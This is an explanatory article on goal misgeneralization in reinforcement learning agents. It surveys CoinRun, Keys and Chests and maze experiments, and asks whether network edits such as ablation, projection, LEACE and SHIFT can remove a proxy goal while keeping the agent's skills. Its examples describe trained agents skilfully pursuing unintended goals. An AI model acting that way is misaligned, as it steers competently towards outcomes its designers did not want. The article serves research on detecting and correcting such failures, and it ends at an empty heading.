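# Entanglement of proxy goals with competence in reinforcement learning agents

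## How can an agent stay skilled while pursuing the wrong goal?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, which from time to time returns a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Designers choose the reward to represent what they want done, and the agent usually learns to do it well. Sometimes, though, training produces a highly skilled agent that pursues a different goal.

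The unintended goal in such a case is a proxy goal, one that matched the intended goal during training but differs from it elsewhere. Competence means the skills the agent uses to reach whatever goal it has, such as finding paths and avoiding obstacles. Someone who finds a proxy goal in a capable agent would want to remove the goal and keep the competence. Whether they can depends on how entangled the two are inside the agent.

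### The parts of an agent

At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels on a screen, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state according to its dynamics, the rules that determine what happens after each action in a given state. For example, an agent that jumps at the edge of a pit lands on the far side, while one that keeps walking falls in. The reward function is a separate rule that assigns a number to each step. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. A trajectory is a record of the states and actions in one full game.

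In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, called the policy network, that converts the agent's observations into action probabilities. The network computes in layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. The constants in these calculations are set during training and fixed afterwards. The numbers the network computes for a particular input are its activations, and these change with every frame of the game. Networks that process images mostly use convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters to every part of the image. The results of each filter form a grid laid out like the image, called a channel. One channel might have high activations wherever there is a vertical edge, another wherever there is something round and yellow.

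Many agents also have a critic, a second output that estimates how much reward is still to come. The policy, called the "actor" in this context, picks the actions, and the training algorithm uses the critic's estimates to judge whether an action turned out better than expected.

### Failing with skill

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent keeps its capabilities out of distribution (in situations unlike those met in training) but pursues the wrong goal. The paper contrasts this with the more familiar failure of capability, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

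*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two cases from a simulated 3D world. An agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that partner capably through a world full of obstacles, collecting repeated penalties and scoring worse than if it had stood still. The distinction matters for safety because an incompetent agent causes accidents, while a competent one with the wrong goal can steer towards outcomes as bad as its skills allow.

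To make their definition exact, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ. On one explanation, something that pursues a reward function R produced it. On the other, a "device" d produced it, meaning a fixed rule from observations to actions with no aim behind it. Averaging over all candidates of each kind gives two probabilities:

A(τ) = Σ P(τ | R) · η(R), summed over reward functions R

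D(τ) = Σ P(τ | d) · η(d), summed over devices d

Here η is the weight each candidate has before any evidence. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if, in the new environment, its reward is low and A(τ) is greater than D(τ) on average over its trajectories. In other words, it scores badly but still appears to be pursuing a goal.

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition in a small grid world, on trajectories they generated by rule. After the goal had moved, a path that ran efficiently to the old goal square had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, the same as a path to the correct square. For a path that wandered at random unless it happened on a memorized route, the probability was 0.0674. The method is hard to extend much further because the sums become intractable in large environments and it is hard to choose sensible weights for every possible objective.

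Capability corresponds roughly to understanding the environment's dynamics, and the goal to the reward function. The dynamics and the reward function are mathematically separate in reinforcement learning, so one can change the reward alone, for example by moving the prize in a maze without moving the walls. An agent can therefore behave in a way that suits the true dynamics but the wrong reward.

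### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. The obstacles in between, some of them moving, kill the character on contact. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character dies or takes the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

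That design does not distinguish "get the coin" from "get to the right-hand end". In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the first version of the 2022 paper, Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin always in its usual place. They then tested it on new levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agent still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level, sometimes running into the coin by accident. The published version reports the same behaviour across ten random seeds, and similar failures in a maze agent and in an agent that collected keys. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the coin example to explain goal misgeneralization.

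The number of coins such an agent collects doesn't reliably indicate its goal, because the coin often lies in its way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) retrained the standard *CoinRun* agent and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a policy that only moved right, with or without jumping, got it in 55.50%. The small difference may arise because the trained agent survives better. Armstrong and colleagues also observed the trained agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found that the agent earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible.

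Koch and colleagues also trained separate agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of levels, then counted how often each agent missed the coin and went on to the end of a test level. This happened less often the more the coin's position had varied in training, and 2% was already enough for a large improvement. A commenter on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) said that 2% reduced these failures by a factor of three. He also noticed that capability failures became more common as the coin was moved in more levels. He guessed that these agents had learned a harder task than running right and were not yet good at it.

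Whether rare exceptions are enough to correct an agent's goal depends on how thorough training is. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal does badly on the true one. Suppose a fraction α of training levels are distinguishing, and total reward per level runs from 0 to 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere then loses at most α on average, because it is optimal on all the other levels. If training can stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible, it can stop at this one whenever α is no larger than ε. So a few per cent of distinguishing levels can correct the goal, but only if training is thorough enough to make ε smaller than the average loss they cause.

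Their own remedy selects training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. In their grid worlds, this reduced goal misgeneralization but did not always prevent it. Armstrong and colleagues built a system that derived two candidate reward functions from unrewarded play in the new levels. A person picked the right one, and further training on it raised the share of coins to 71.70%. These remedies all change the training levels or the reward, and none removes the proxy goal from an already trained network.

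### Looking inside the CoinRun agent

It is harder to say whether the network detected the coin at all. Attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input contributes to an output, for example by calculating how far the output would shift if a given pixel changed slightly. jbkjr and Langosco applied these methods to the critic's estimate, using tools from an earlier study of a CoinRun agent. The coin appeared to raise the estimate in ordinary levels, but this contribution generally disappeared in levels where the coin had been moved. A search for the features that the network detects gave less clear results. One feature picked out coins in ordinary levels, but with moved coins several features mixed coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground.

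Jacob Hilton, who had worked on the earlier study, urged some caution in the comments because the altered levels came from a slightly different version of the game, so their images differed more from the network's training images than the experimenters had realized. He also noted that a weaker contribution from the coin could mean either that the network detected the coin less or that the critic made less use of that detection.

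In a later, more direct analysis, Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than at earlier stages, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Attribution maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, though the maps alone could not rule out that the coin had some effect.

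All of this concerns the critic, which does not choose the actions. The evidence about the policy was again behavioural. The researchers built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The actor's proxy was evidently "move right", while the critic's was something like "be at the wall". Yet both outputs came from one shared convolutional network, so even in this small agent it is not obvious what "the goal in the network" would refer to.

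### Behaviour and storage

Goal misgeneralization is defined by behaviour. Koch and colleagues attribute an objective to a system whenever describing it as pursuing that objective helps predict what it does, without assuming that the agent represents the objective explicitly. Shah and colleagues also require no internal representation of a goal. The grid-world test illustrates this by using the definition to sort paths that no neural network had produced.

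The agent that ran past the coin could have had either of two very different networks. In one, some group of activations represents a target at the far right, and the rest of the network works out how to reach whatever the target is. If the target were overwritten with the coin's location, the same machinery would take the agent to the coin. The other network has only a large stock of learned responses, such as pressing right on open ground and jumping right at a pit, and its "goal" is the direction these responses have in common. All of that network's skill at avoiding obstacles is therefore also part of the proxy goal. The two agents could follow identical trajectories. The distinction between dynamics and reward doesn't settle which network training has produced, because both belong to the environment and a policy network need not contain a separate copy of either.

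More behavioural data would not show where in the network an agent's choices come from. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours, then offered each agent pairs of objects, most of which it had never encountered in training. For each agent, they gave every object a single score, and these scores predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Preferences can evidently be quite orderly out of distribution. But the scores summarize choices and would fit equally well whichever part of the network produced them.

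Even naming an agent's goal from its behaviour requires strong assumptions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists full observability, optimal pursuit of the goal, perfect generalization to new environments and an observer who can design those environments. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that a measure of goals must also distinguish being directed at something from being able to reach it. They give the example of a stone that craves cheese but cannot move, so its behaviour provides no evidence for or against the craving.

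An agent that lost its competence would be in much the same position as the stone, whatever its network still contained. In CoinRun, the agent stayed competent because the researchers moved the coin and left the network alone. Watching it run to the right can't show whether it would stay competent if they changed the network to remove the proxy goal.

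## What does it mean for a goal and a skill to be entangled?

A proxy goal is entangled with an agent's competence when no available edit to the trained network removes the goal without a substantial loss of competence. An edit is a direct change to the network, made either by overwriting some of its activations while it runs or by altering its weights, the values set during training.

People call a goal and a skill "entangled" in several different situations. The same activations may serve both. Pursuing the proxy goal may be a step that the task requires. The goal and the skill may both depend on one piece of information, such as where an object is. Or they may be unrelated and overlap only because the network lacks the capacity to represent them separately. These cases differ in what an edit to the network would break and in whether a better edit would help.

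### Shared representation

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, examines an agent trained on Heist, a maze game. The agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. To find out how the network marked its current target, the researchers ran the agent through a T-shaped maze. At every step they swapped the object at the end of one arm and kept everything else the same.

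The same channels were active for all four objects, including blue keys and gems, but at different average levels. The averages rose and fell together as the agent moved, with mean correlations of 0.956 in one convolutional layer and 0.931 in the next. Within a channel, areas of strongly negative activation followed the layout of the maze and marked where the agent still had to go.

One grid of numbers therefore carries information about both the target and the way through the maze. Setting the whole channel to zero to stop the agent pursuing blue keys would probably also remove information it needs to reach anything else.

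### Functional dependence

Langosco and colleagues adapted Heist into a game called Keys and Chests, following a suggestion that Matthew Barnett made in 2019. The agent picks up a key by walking over it. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key is used up. Only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

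In the test mazes, the agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use at most half of them. The extra keys earned no reward, and collecting them delayed the remaining reward. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of a game trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, displayed in the top right corner of the screen, while chests remained unopened. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

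In the version rebuilt by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The agent could open at most three chests in either. In those training levels, every key could open a chest and there was always another chest nearby, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test levels, seven of the ten keys were useless. With ordinary training, agents kept collecting too many keys unless about 10% of their training levels had the same ratio of keys to chests as the test levels.

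Key-seeking is the wrong final goal, but the agent needs it because no chest opens without a key. An edit that removed all key-seeking would also stop the agent opening chests, except with keys it picked up by accident. This would happen even if the network kept key-seeking and path-finding in entirely separate places. The loss comes from the rules of the game, so a better editing technique wouldn't prevent it.

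The designers want a narrower change, in which the agent looks for keys only until it has enough for the remaining chests. This requires the network to compare the number of keys the agent holds with the number of chests left. Keys were always scarce in training, so the comparison never mattered and the network may not have learned to make it. In that case, an edit would have to add the comparison as well as remove part of what the network learned.

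### Shared information

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined an agent that had learned to find cheese near the top right corner of mazes. At a layer about halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the cheese's location. They call these channels a representation of the agent's goal. But one could equally call them a record of the cheese's location, which an agent needs to find a route to it.

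This difficulty is greater in an agent that plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The network plans by extending chains of moves forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goal squares. If an edit erased the location of a goal square, the network couldn't start the backward chain from that square. The agent would look as if it had lost its ability to plan, even though its planning machinery was intact.

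We can tell the difference by giving the agent another location. If the agent then finds its way there, the edit removed an input to the skill and left the skill intact.

### Crowding

A feature is some property that a network registers, such as the presence of a buzzsaw. In the simplest models of how networks store features, each one has its own direction in the space of activations. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the activations h as a sum of these directions w, each multiplied by the value f of its feature:

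h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. If there are more features than dimensions, a situation called superposition, some of the directions must overlap. Suppose each direction has length 1. Reading the value of feature i along its own direction then gives

fᵢ + Σ fⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ), summed over the other features j

The extra terms are interference. Features for "top right corner" and "dead end ahead" might overlap like this even though nothing in the game connects them, and an edit along one feature's direction would then disturb the other feature.

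Features can also overlap because they are related, not only because the network lacks room. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives the example of a network that represents rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors share dimensions because the relationships between them matter, as do heads and tails, while the two groups stay at right angles to each other. Adding dimensions would reduce crowding but would not necessarily remove this kind of overlap.

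A single neuron can respond to both a goal and an obstacle even if the directions that represent them don't overlap. The two directions can be at right angles to each other while both are at a slant to the individual neurons, so each neuron responds to both features. Disabling the neuron would then damage both features, while an edit along one feature's direction would affect only that feature.

The Heist researchers tested whether crowding explained their shared channels. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few active units from a larger set and can sometimes separate crowded features. With four times as many units as channels, individual units still responded to several objects at different levels. This is evidence against crowding, but it isn't decisive, because a good score doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the network's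 own features. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well on several evaluations as fully trained ones.

### A test with two measurements

An edit that leaves an agent unable to move also stops it pursuing the proxy. A useful test therefore needs two numbers. Let P be how often the agent pursues the proxy when the proxy and the intended goal conflict, and let C be its success rate on tasks where the proxy neither helps nor hinders. For each edit, the researcher measures both falls:

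ΔP = P before the edit − P after it

ΔC = C before the edit − C after it

A clean removal of the goal gives a large ΔP and a ΔC close to zero. The goal and the competence are entangled with respect to a class of edits if every edit in the class that makes ΔP large also makes ΔC large. Researchers have to decide in advance what counts as large.

The tasks for C have to be neutral because the proxy would otherwise distort the score. Removing a proxy that helps on a task lowers the score even if every skill remains intact, while removing one that hinders raises the score and can hide real damage to skills. In Keys and Chests, a neutral level might contain chests but no loose keys, with enough keys already in the agent's inventory. (The agent sometimes chased the inventory display, so the display would need some thought.) An edit that removed key-seeking might then leave the agent's skills unharmed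 on this measure, even though it would ruin the score on ordinary levels. Neutral levels are harder to build for a proxy like "move right", which affects behaviour all the time. The best substitute is probably a balanced set of levels, with as many coins to the agent's left as to its right.

Brown and Young measured preference and failure separately in their maze experiments. For each pair of objects, they ran 100 episodes and recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. But an agent that reaches neither may have lost either the skill or the goal, and competence can be observed only in an agent that still pursues something. The maze agent with the cheese-tracking channels is a good subject because it goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others.

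Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made an early set of such measurements on a CoinRun agent in *Understanding RL Vision*. They edited the agent's weights by hand to blind it to particular hazards, then ran each version on 10,000 levels. The edits removed hazard detection rather than a goal, but they measured both the intended effect and the side effects. The table gives the percentage of levels each agent failed, by cause.

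| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The buzzsaw edit had no measurable side effects, but it was far from complete (bottom row). When the researchers repeated the procedure, they could not get beyond about 50% blindness without harming the agent's other abilities. So the same hazard looks separable if one attempts a partial removal but entangled if one attempts a total one. It is therefore better to report ΔP and ΔC at several edit strengths than at one.

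*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) uses a similar pair of measures for edits to a language model. Completeness is how thoroughly an edit changes the targeted property, and selectivity is how little it changes other properties. The paper combines them in a harmonic mean, 2CS/(C + S), where C is now completeness and S is selectivity, so an edit that does nothing scores zero despite its perfect selectivity. Every method tested showed a tradeoff between the two. Both were measured with probes, classifiers that predict a property from the model's activations. ΔP and ΔC are based on the agent's behavior, and the two kinds of measurement can differ because a goal might remain readable in the activations after it has stopped influencing any action.

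### Which edits, and at which layer?

One successful edit is enough to show that a goal is separable, but a failed edit doesn't show that it is entangled, because a different edit might work. *Searching for Goals* reports both a failure and a success with a single agent, a network of about 5 million weights that played Craftax, a survival game resembling Minecraft. The experimenters tried to give the agent new goals by adding directions that probes had associated with those goals to its activations, but this failed. They then retrained copies of the agent on altered rewards, for example rewarding only the killing of cows, and transplanted the most-changed weights into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy on the new task.

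A crude edit changed the Heist agent's target, even though its channels looked thoroughly shared. Before the edit, the agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time in a maze without locks. After the researchers added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it went to the green key 94% of the time and still navigated well. The level of activation distinguished the targets, so shifting that level could change the agent's target even though zeroing the channel could not. The researchers caution that the shift may work by imitating a later stage of the game rather than by using the network's normal way of choosing a target.

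Crowding offers an even simpler case. Suppose two features share one dimension, where the first makes the activation positive and the second makes it negative. Deleting the dimension, which is a linear edit, removes both features. A nonlinear edit can separate them. Replacing only positive values with zero removes the first feature and leaves the second almost unchanged, provided the two rarely occur together.

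If every possible edit were allowed, no goal would ever count as entangled with anything, because retraining all the weights can turn one agent into practically any other. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about methods that match parts of a network to the steps of a proposed algorithm. If the matching function may be arbitrarily complicated, then under reasonable assumptions any network matches any algorithm. The paper reports perfect matches on a language task even for randomly initialized networks that had learned nothing. A sufficiently flexible method can therefore produce a separate "goal" that comes from the method rather than the network. Researchers need to fix the class of edits before they test, and keep it narrow enough that an attempt to separate the goal from the skill could fail.

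The layer matters as much as the method. In the Heist network, probes at the third convolutional layer identified the current target with 99.3% accuracy and the direction of the next move with 63.6%. At the second-to-last layer, the figures were 76.8% and 67.3%, and at the last layer both were at chance. The researchers conclude that the network first determines the target and then computes the movement. An edit made early enough can change the target before the network uses it to compute directions. The output contains only a probability for each action, so the probability of "right" doesn't distinguish between heading for a coin and heading for a wall.

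Intervening as early as possible isn't a general solution either. One can hide the cheese by erasing it from the image, but a goal like "move right" doesn't correspond to particular pixels that could be erased. Canby and colleagues found no method that was reliable at every layer of their language model. Nonlinear edits did better in the early and middle layers, and linear edits did better in the later layers.

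### A new destination or a new kind of aim

Suppose an agent uses a rule g to pick a target location T from its observation o, so that T = g(o). Editing the agent's goal can then mean overwriting T, which sends the agent to a new place, or replacing g, which gives it a new kind of aim.

Mini and colleagues partly succeeded in redirecting an agent's route-finding to locations other than the cheese or the corner. They set one activation out of 32,768, in a cheese-tracking channel, to a large positive value, and the agent often went to the corresponding region of the maze. Some locations were hard to steer it to, and it sometimes ignored the edit, much as it sometimes ignores real cheese. The edit did not give the agent a new rule for choosing destinations, so the experimenters would have to choose a location again in the next maze.

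Many goals don't depend on a fixed location. In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere in the maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. It evidently chose by colour, and moving a location signal around the maze would not make it choose by shape.

The Heist researchers ran into the same limit. Setting activations to zero in one region of the maze made the agent avoid that region, even after they shuffled the objects and whichever object was there. The edit changed which places the agent avoided without changing how it ranked keys and gems.

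Further training can give an agent a new goal without removing the old one. When Brown and Young trained agents to reach one object and then another, preferences for the first object's colour and shape persisted after the second stage, even if the second object had neither. The Craftax experimenters could steer their agent towards hunting cows or building bridges across water by transplanting weights, but both behaviours had already been useful to it in ordinary play. They suspect that the transplanted weights strengthened existing habits, and they found no common set of goal weights that could direct the agent towards an arbitrary new goal.

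## How does removing part of a network test for entanglement?

The most direct test for entanglement is to remove, or ablate, whatever seems to carry the proxy goal, then let the agent keep playing and measure ΔP and ΔC. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) compare ablation to lesion studies in neuroscience, where a deficit after damage to a brain region suggests that the region helped produce the lost behaviour. They also point out that ablation tests whether a network uses a concept, but not how it uses it.

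"Removal" covers several different operations, and some of them take out much more than others.

### Replacing whole activations

Let S be the part of the network to disable, such as one channel, and let h_S(o) be its activations for observation o. The usual replacements are:

Zero ablation: h_S(o) → 0

Mean ablation: h_S(o) → the average of h_S over many observations

Resampling ablation: h_S(o) → h_S(o′), where o′ is some other observation

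Setting a channel to zero isn't always neutral. In the Heist agent, a channel's average level depended on the current target, so zero is just another level, and possibly one that the network never produces. Mean ablation keeps the level normal and removes only the differences between observations, but the average of a thousand maze maps doesn't match any maze. Resampling gives the later layers a realistic map of the wrong maze, so the agent may try to walk down a corridor that doesn't exist. It would then fail because of false information rather than a missing skill.

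All of these edits replace everything in S, whether it serves the goal or a skill. An edit that removes only one of the two has to act on a direction in activation space.

### Removing a direction

A steering vector s is the difference between two averages, for example the average activations with a coin in view minus the average without one. (Mini and colleagues made such vectors for the cheese and for the top right corner of their mazes.) Subtracting it, with a strength c, gives

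h′ = h − c·s

Subtracting a fixed vector moves every observation's activations by the same amount, so the differences between observations remain. Suppose the activations along s are 1 when a coin is visible and 0 when it isn't. Subtracting 1 turns these values into 0 and −1. Later layers can still distinguish the two cases, although the subtraction may well change what the agent does.

Projection does delete it. If v is a direction of length 1, then

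h′ = h − (v·h)v

has no component along v for any observation. In a convolutional layer, v has one entry per channel and the edit applies at every position in the image.

The damage to a skill depends on the angle between v and the direction that the skill uses. Take a layer with only two activations, h = (x, y), and let the proxy goal's direction be v = (1, 0). Suppose later layers compute a skill signal, such as "there is a pit ahead", along a direction w at angle θ to v, so that w = (cos θ, sin θ). The skill signal is

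before the edit: w·h = x cos θ + y sin θ

after the edit: w·h′ = y sin θ

If x and y are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, the signal's variance is cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 before the edit and sin²θ after it. The signal therefore loses none of its variance at 90°, 25% at 60°, and 75% at 30°. The correlation between the old and new signals is sin θ, or about 0.87 at 60° and 0.5 at 30°. Whether the agent still jumps in time depends on how precise the signal has to be.

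In a larger layer, two random directions are nearly at right angles. With m dimensions, the average squared cosine between them is 1/m, so projecting out a random direction in a layer of 128 channels would remove less than 1% of a skill's variance on average. A large loss from projecting out one goal direction is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. All these figures assume equal variance in every direction, which real activations rarely have.

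### Finding the direction from labelled data

In practice, researchers have to estimate v. They label each observation by whether some property is present, then look for directions that predict the label.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) does this in rounds. One fits a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations, rescales its weights to a vector u₁ of length 1, and projects that direction out:

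h⁽¹⁾ = h − (u₁·h)u₁

Then one fits a new classifier to h⁽¹⁾ and projects out its direction u₂. Each round removes one more dimension, and the rounds continue until classifiers can no longer predict the label.

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the rounds with a single calculation. It proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when the average activations are the same for every value of the label. This is equivalent to every activation having zero covariance with the label. For a yes/no label z, let a be the vector of covariances between the activations and z, let μ be the average activations, and let Σ be their covariance matrix (assumed invertible here). The edit is then

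h′ = h − a · [aᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [aᵀΣ⁻¹a]

The general formula follows the same logic. It subtracts the average activation, rescales the activations to have equal variance in all directions, finds the part that correlates with the label, undoes the rescaling and subtracts the result from the original activations. Among all edits that remove this correlation by multiplying the activations by a matrix and adding a constant, this one makes the smallest mean squared change. When the variance is already equal in all directions, the edit is an ordinary projection, except that it sets the removed component to its average instead of zero.

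*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (Razdan and Balamurugan, 2026) compared the two methods on traits such as sycophancy in three language models. Before any edit, newly fitted classifiers detected the traits with 89.3% accuracy on unseen questions. LEACE lowered this to 66.3% by removing one dimension, while INLP needed 20 dimensions to reach 66.9%. Neither reached the 50% expected from guessing, because the guarantee covers the data used for fitting and the test questions were new. Another edit shrank the relevant directions without deleting them. Accuracy stayed at 89.3%, since a newly fitted classifier can undo the shrinking by using larger weights.

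### When the proxy and the intended goal coincide

The LEACE formula depends on the labels only through a. Suppose a researcher labels CoinRun observations from ordinary levels twice, first by whether the coin is visible and then by whether the end wall is visible. If the two labels agree on every observation, a is the same for both, so the edit that erases the wall also erases the coin.

In a small example, the first activation is 1 when the coin is visible and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 when the wall is visible and 0 otherwise. Each also has a little independent noise of equal size. Half of the observations in the fitting data contain both objects and half contain neither. Ignoring the noise, the edit has the following effect.

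| Visible | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Coin and wall | (1, 1) | (½, ½) |
| Neither | (0, 0) | (½, ½) |
| Coin only | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Wall only | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The edit makes both the coin and the wall undetectable in ordinary levels, but it has no effect in levels where the two are in different places. An agent that used to run past a misplaced coin would presumably keep doing so. The method removes what the two labels have in common and cannot single out the proxy.

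Fitting the edit on levels where the coin has moved fixes this. If the coin and wall vary independently in those levels, the covariance vector for the wall is (0, ¼), and the edit sets the second activation to ½ and leaves the first unchanged. Such levels are easy to build in CoinRun only because the researchers already know which proxy they are looking for.

### Removing a misleading cue from a classifier

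In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) fixed this problem in a classifier without using such data. The classifier predicted people's professions from their biographies, using the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Every professor in its training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so it could succeed by detecting gender alone. On balanced test data, its answers matched the person's gender far more often than their profession.

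Their method, SHIFT, uses sparse autoencoders to rewrite the activations as sums of features. It then uses gradients to estimate how much the classifier's output would change if each feature were set to zero. A person inspected the 67 features in the resulting circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. In another version, the researchers also refitted the final linear classifier on the same biased data, with those features still set to zero.

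| Classifier | Profession accuracy (%) | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy in worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then refitted | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Fitted on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The groups in the last column are male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. After SHIFT and refitting, the classifier performed almost as well as one trained on balanced data. Disabling neurons instead of autoencoder features was much less effective, raising profession accuracy to only 75.5%, even though the neurons were chosen using balanced data.

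SHIFT succeeds where LEACE would fail because a person supplies the distinction that is missing from the labels. A language model can also fill this role. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) used one as the judge and found that the same kind of removal improved a biased classifier built on the larger Gemma-2-2B. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) used SHIFT as a baseline on the same set of biographies.

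### An eraser that damages the skill

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, tested INLP in a setting where it should have had no effect. They trained classifiers on data where a misleading concept never varied, so the classifiers did not use it, and then applied INLP to remove the concept. In one task, the classifier detected number words such as "fifteen" in a sentence, and the concept was the sentence's length. As INLP continued, accuracy at detecting number words fell to 50%, no better than guessing. It fell faster when length and number words were more closely correlated in the data that INLP used. On a task about contradictions between sentences, accuracy also dropped to chance whenever there was any correlation. On two sets of tweets, it dropped below 60%.

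INLP can go wrong when it fits the probe, the classifier used to find the concept. Kumar and colleagues consider a favourable case in which the concept and the main task use separate activations and the concept's activations alone predict its label perfectly. A common way to fit a classifier is to maximize the margin, the distance between the dividing line and the nearest examples. If the main task's activations help separate those examples, the probe will give them some weight to widen the margin, even though its accuracy is already perfect without them. This tilts the probe's direction towards the main task's activations.

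The angle example shows what a tilt costs. Suppose the true goal and skill directions are at right angles, but the probe's direction is tilted 30° from the goal towards the skill. It is then 60° from the skill. With equal variance, projecting it out removes 75% of the goal signal's variance and 25% of the skill's. The edit also mixes the two. If g is the goal direction and w the skill direction, the skill signal was w·h and becomes

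0.75(w·h) − 0.43(g·h)

The skill signal now depends on the goal feature, which it did not before. Kumar and colleagues observed the same effect. Stopping INLP as soon as main-task accuracy began to fall could leave the number-word classifier more sensitive to sentence length than it was at the start.

Someone testing an agent this way might conclude that its goal and skills were entangled when the apparent entanglement came only from a poorly chosen probe direction. LEACE doesn't fit a probe, but it has the same underlying problem. If a proxy label is correlated with a skill in the fitting data, the skill's activations will have different averages for the two label values, and LEACE must remove that difference too.

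### What changes when the network acts

An agent's actions help determine what it observes next, whereas a classifier's output for one biography doesn't affect which biography it receives next. An agent's small errors can therefore add up. Suppose an edit makes the CoinRun agent fatally misjudge one jump in a hundred. It will survive about 90% of levels with ten jumps, but only about 37% of levels with a hundred. The edit's ΔC therefore depends on the length of the level.

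Errors that aren't fatal also matter because they take the agent to places it never visited in training, where it may make further mistakes that have little to do with what the edit removed. But a maze agent that takes a wrong turn can often go back, so some damage to a skill may hardly affect the final score. One can separate these effects by running the edited network on observations recorded from the original agent and comparing the two networks' action probabilities. If the probabilities barely differ but ΔC is large in full games, most of the loss builds up during play.

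The classifier also benefited from pretraining. Before anyone used Pythia-70M to predict professions from biased data, it had learned from a wide range of text in which nurses can be men, which would have favored representing gender and profession separately. An agent that starts from random weights and only ever finds coins beside end walls has no such varied training, so it may not develop a separate coin feature that a person could keep while removing others.

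Finally, the classifier still had to choose a profession after losing the gender cue, and it still had information about professions to use. An agent that loses its proxy goal may have no other goal to pursue, in which case its score would no longer reflect its skills.

### Ablation in game-playing agents

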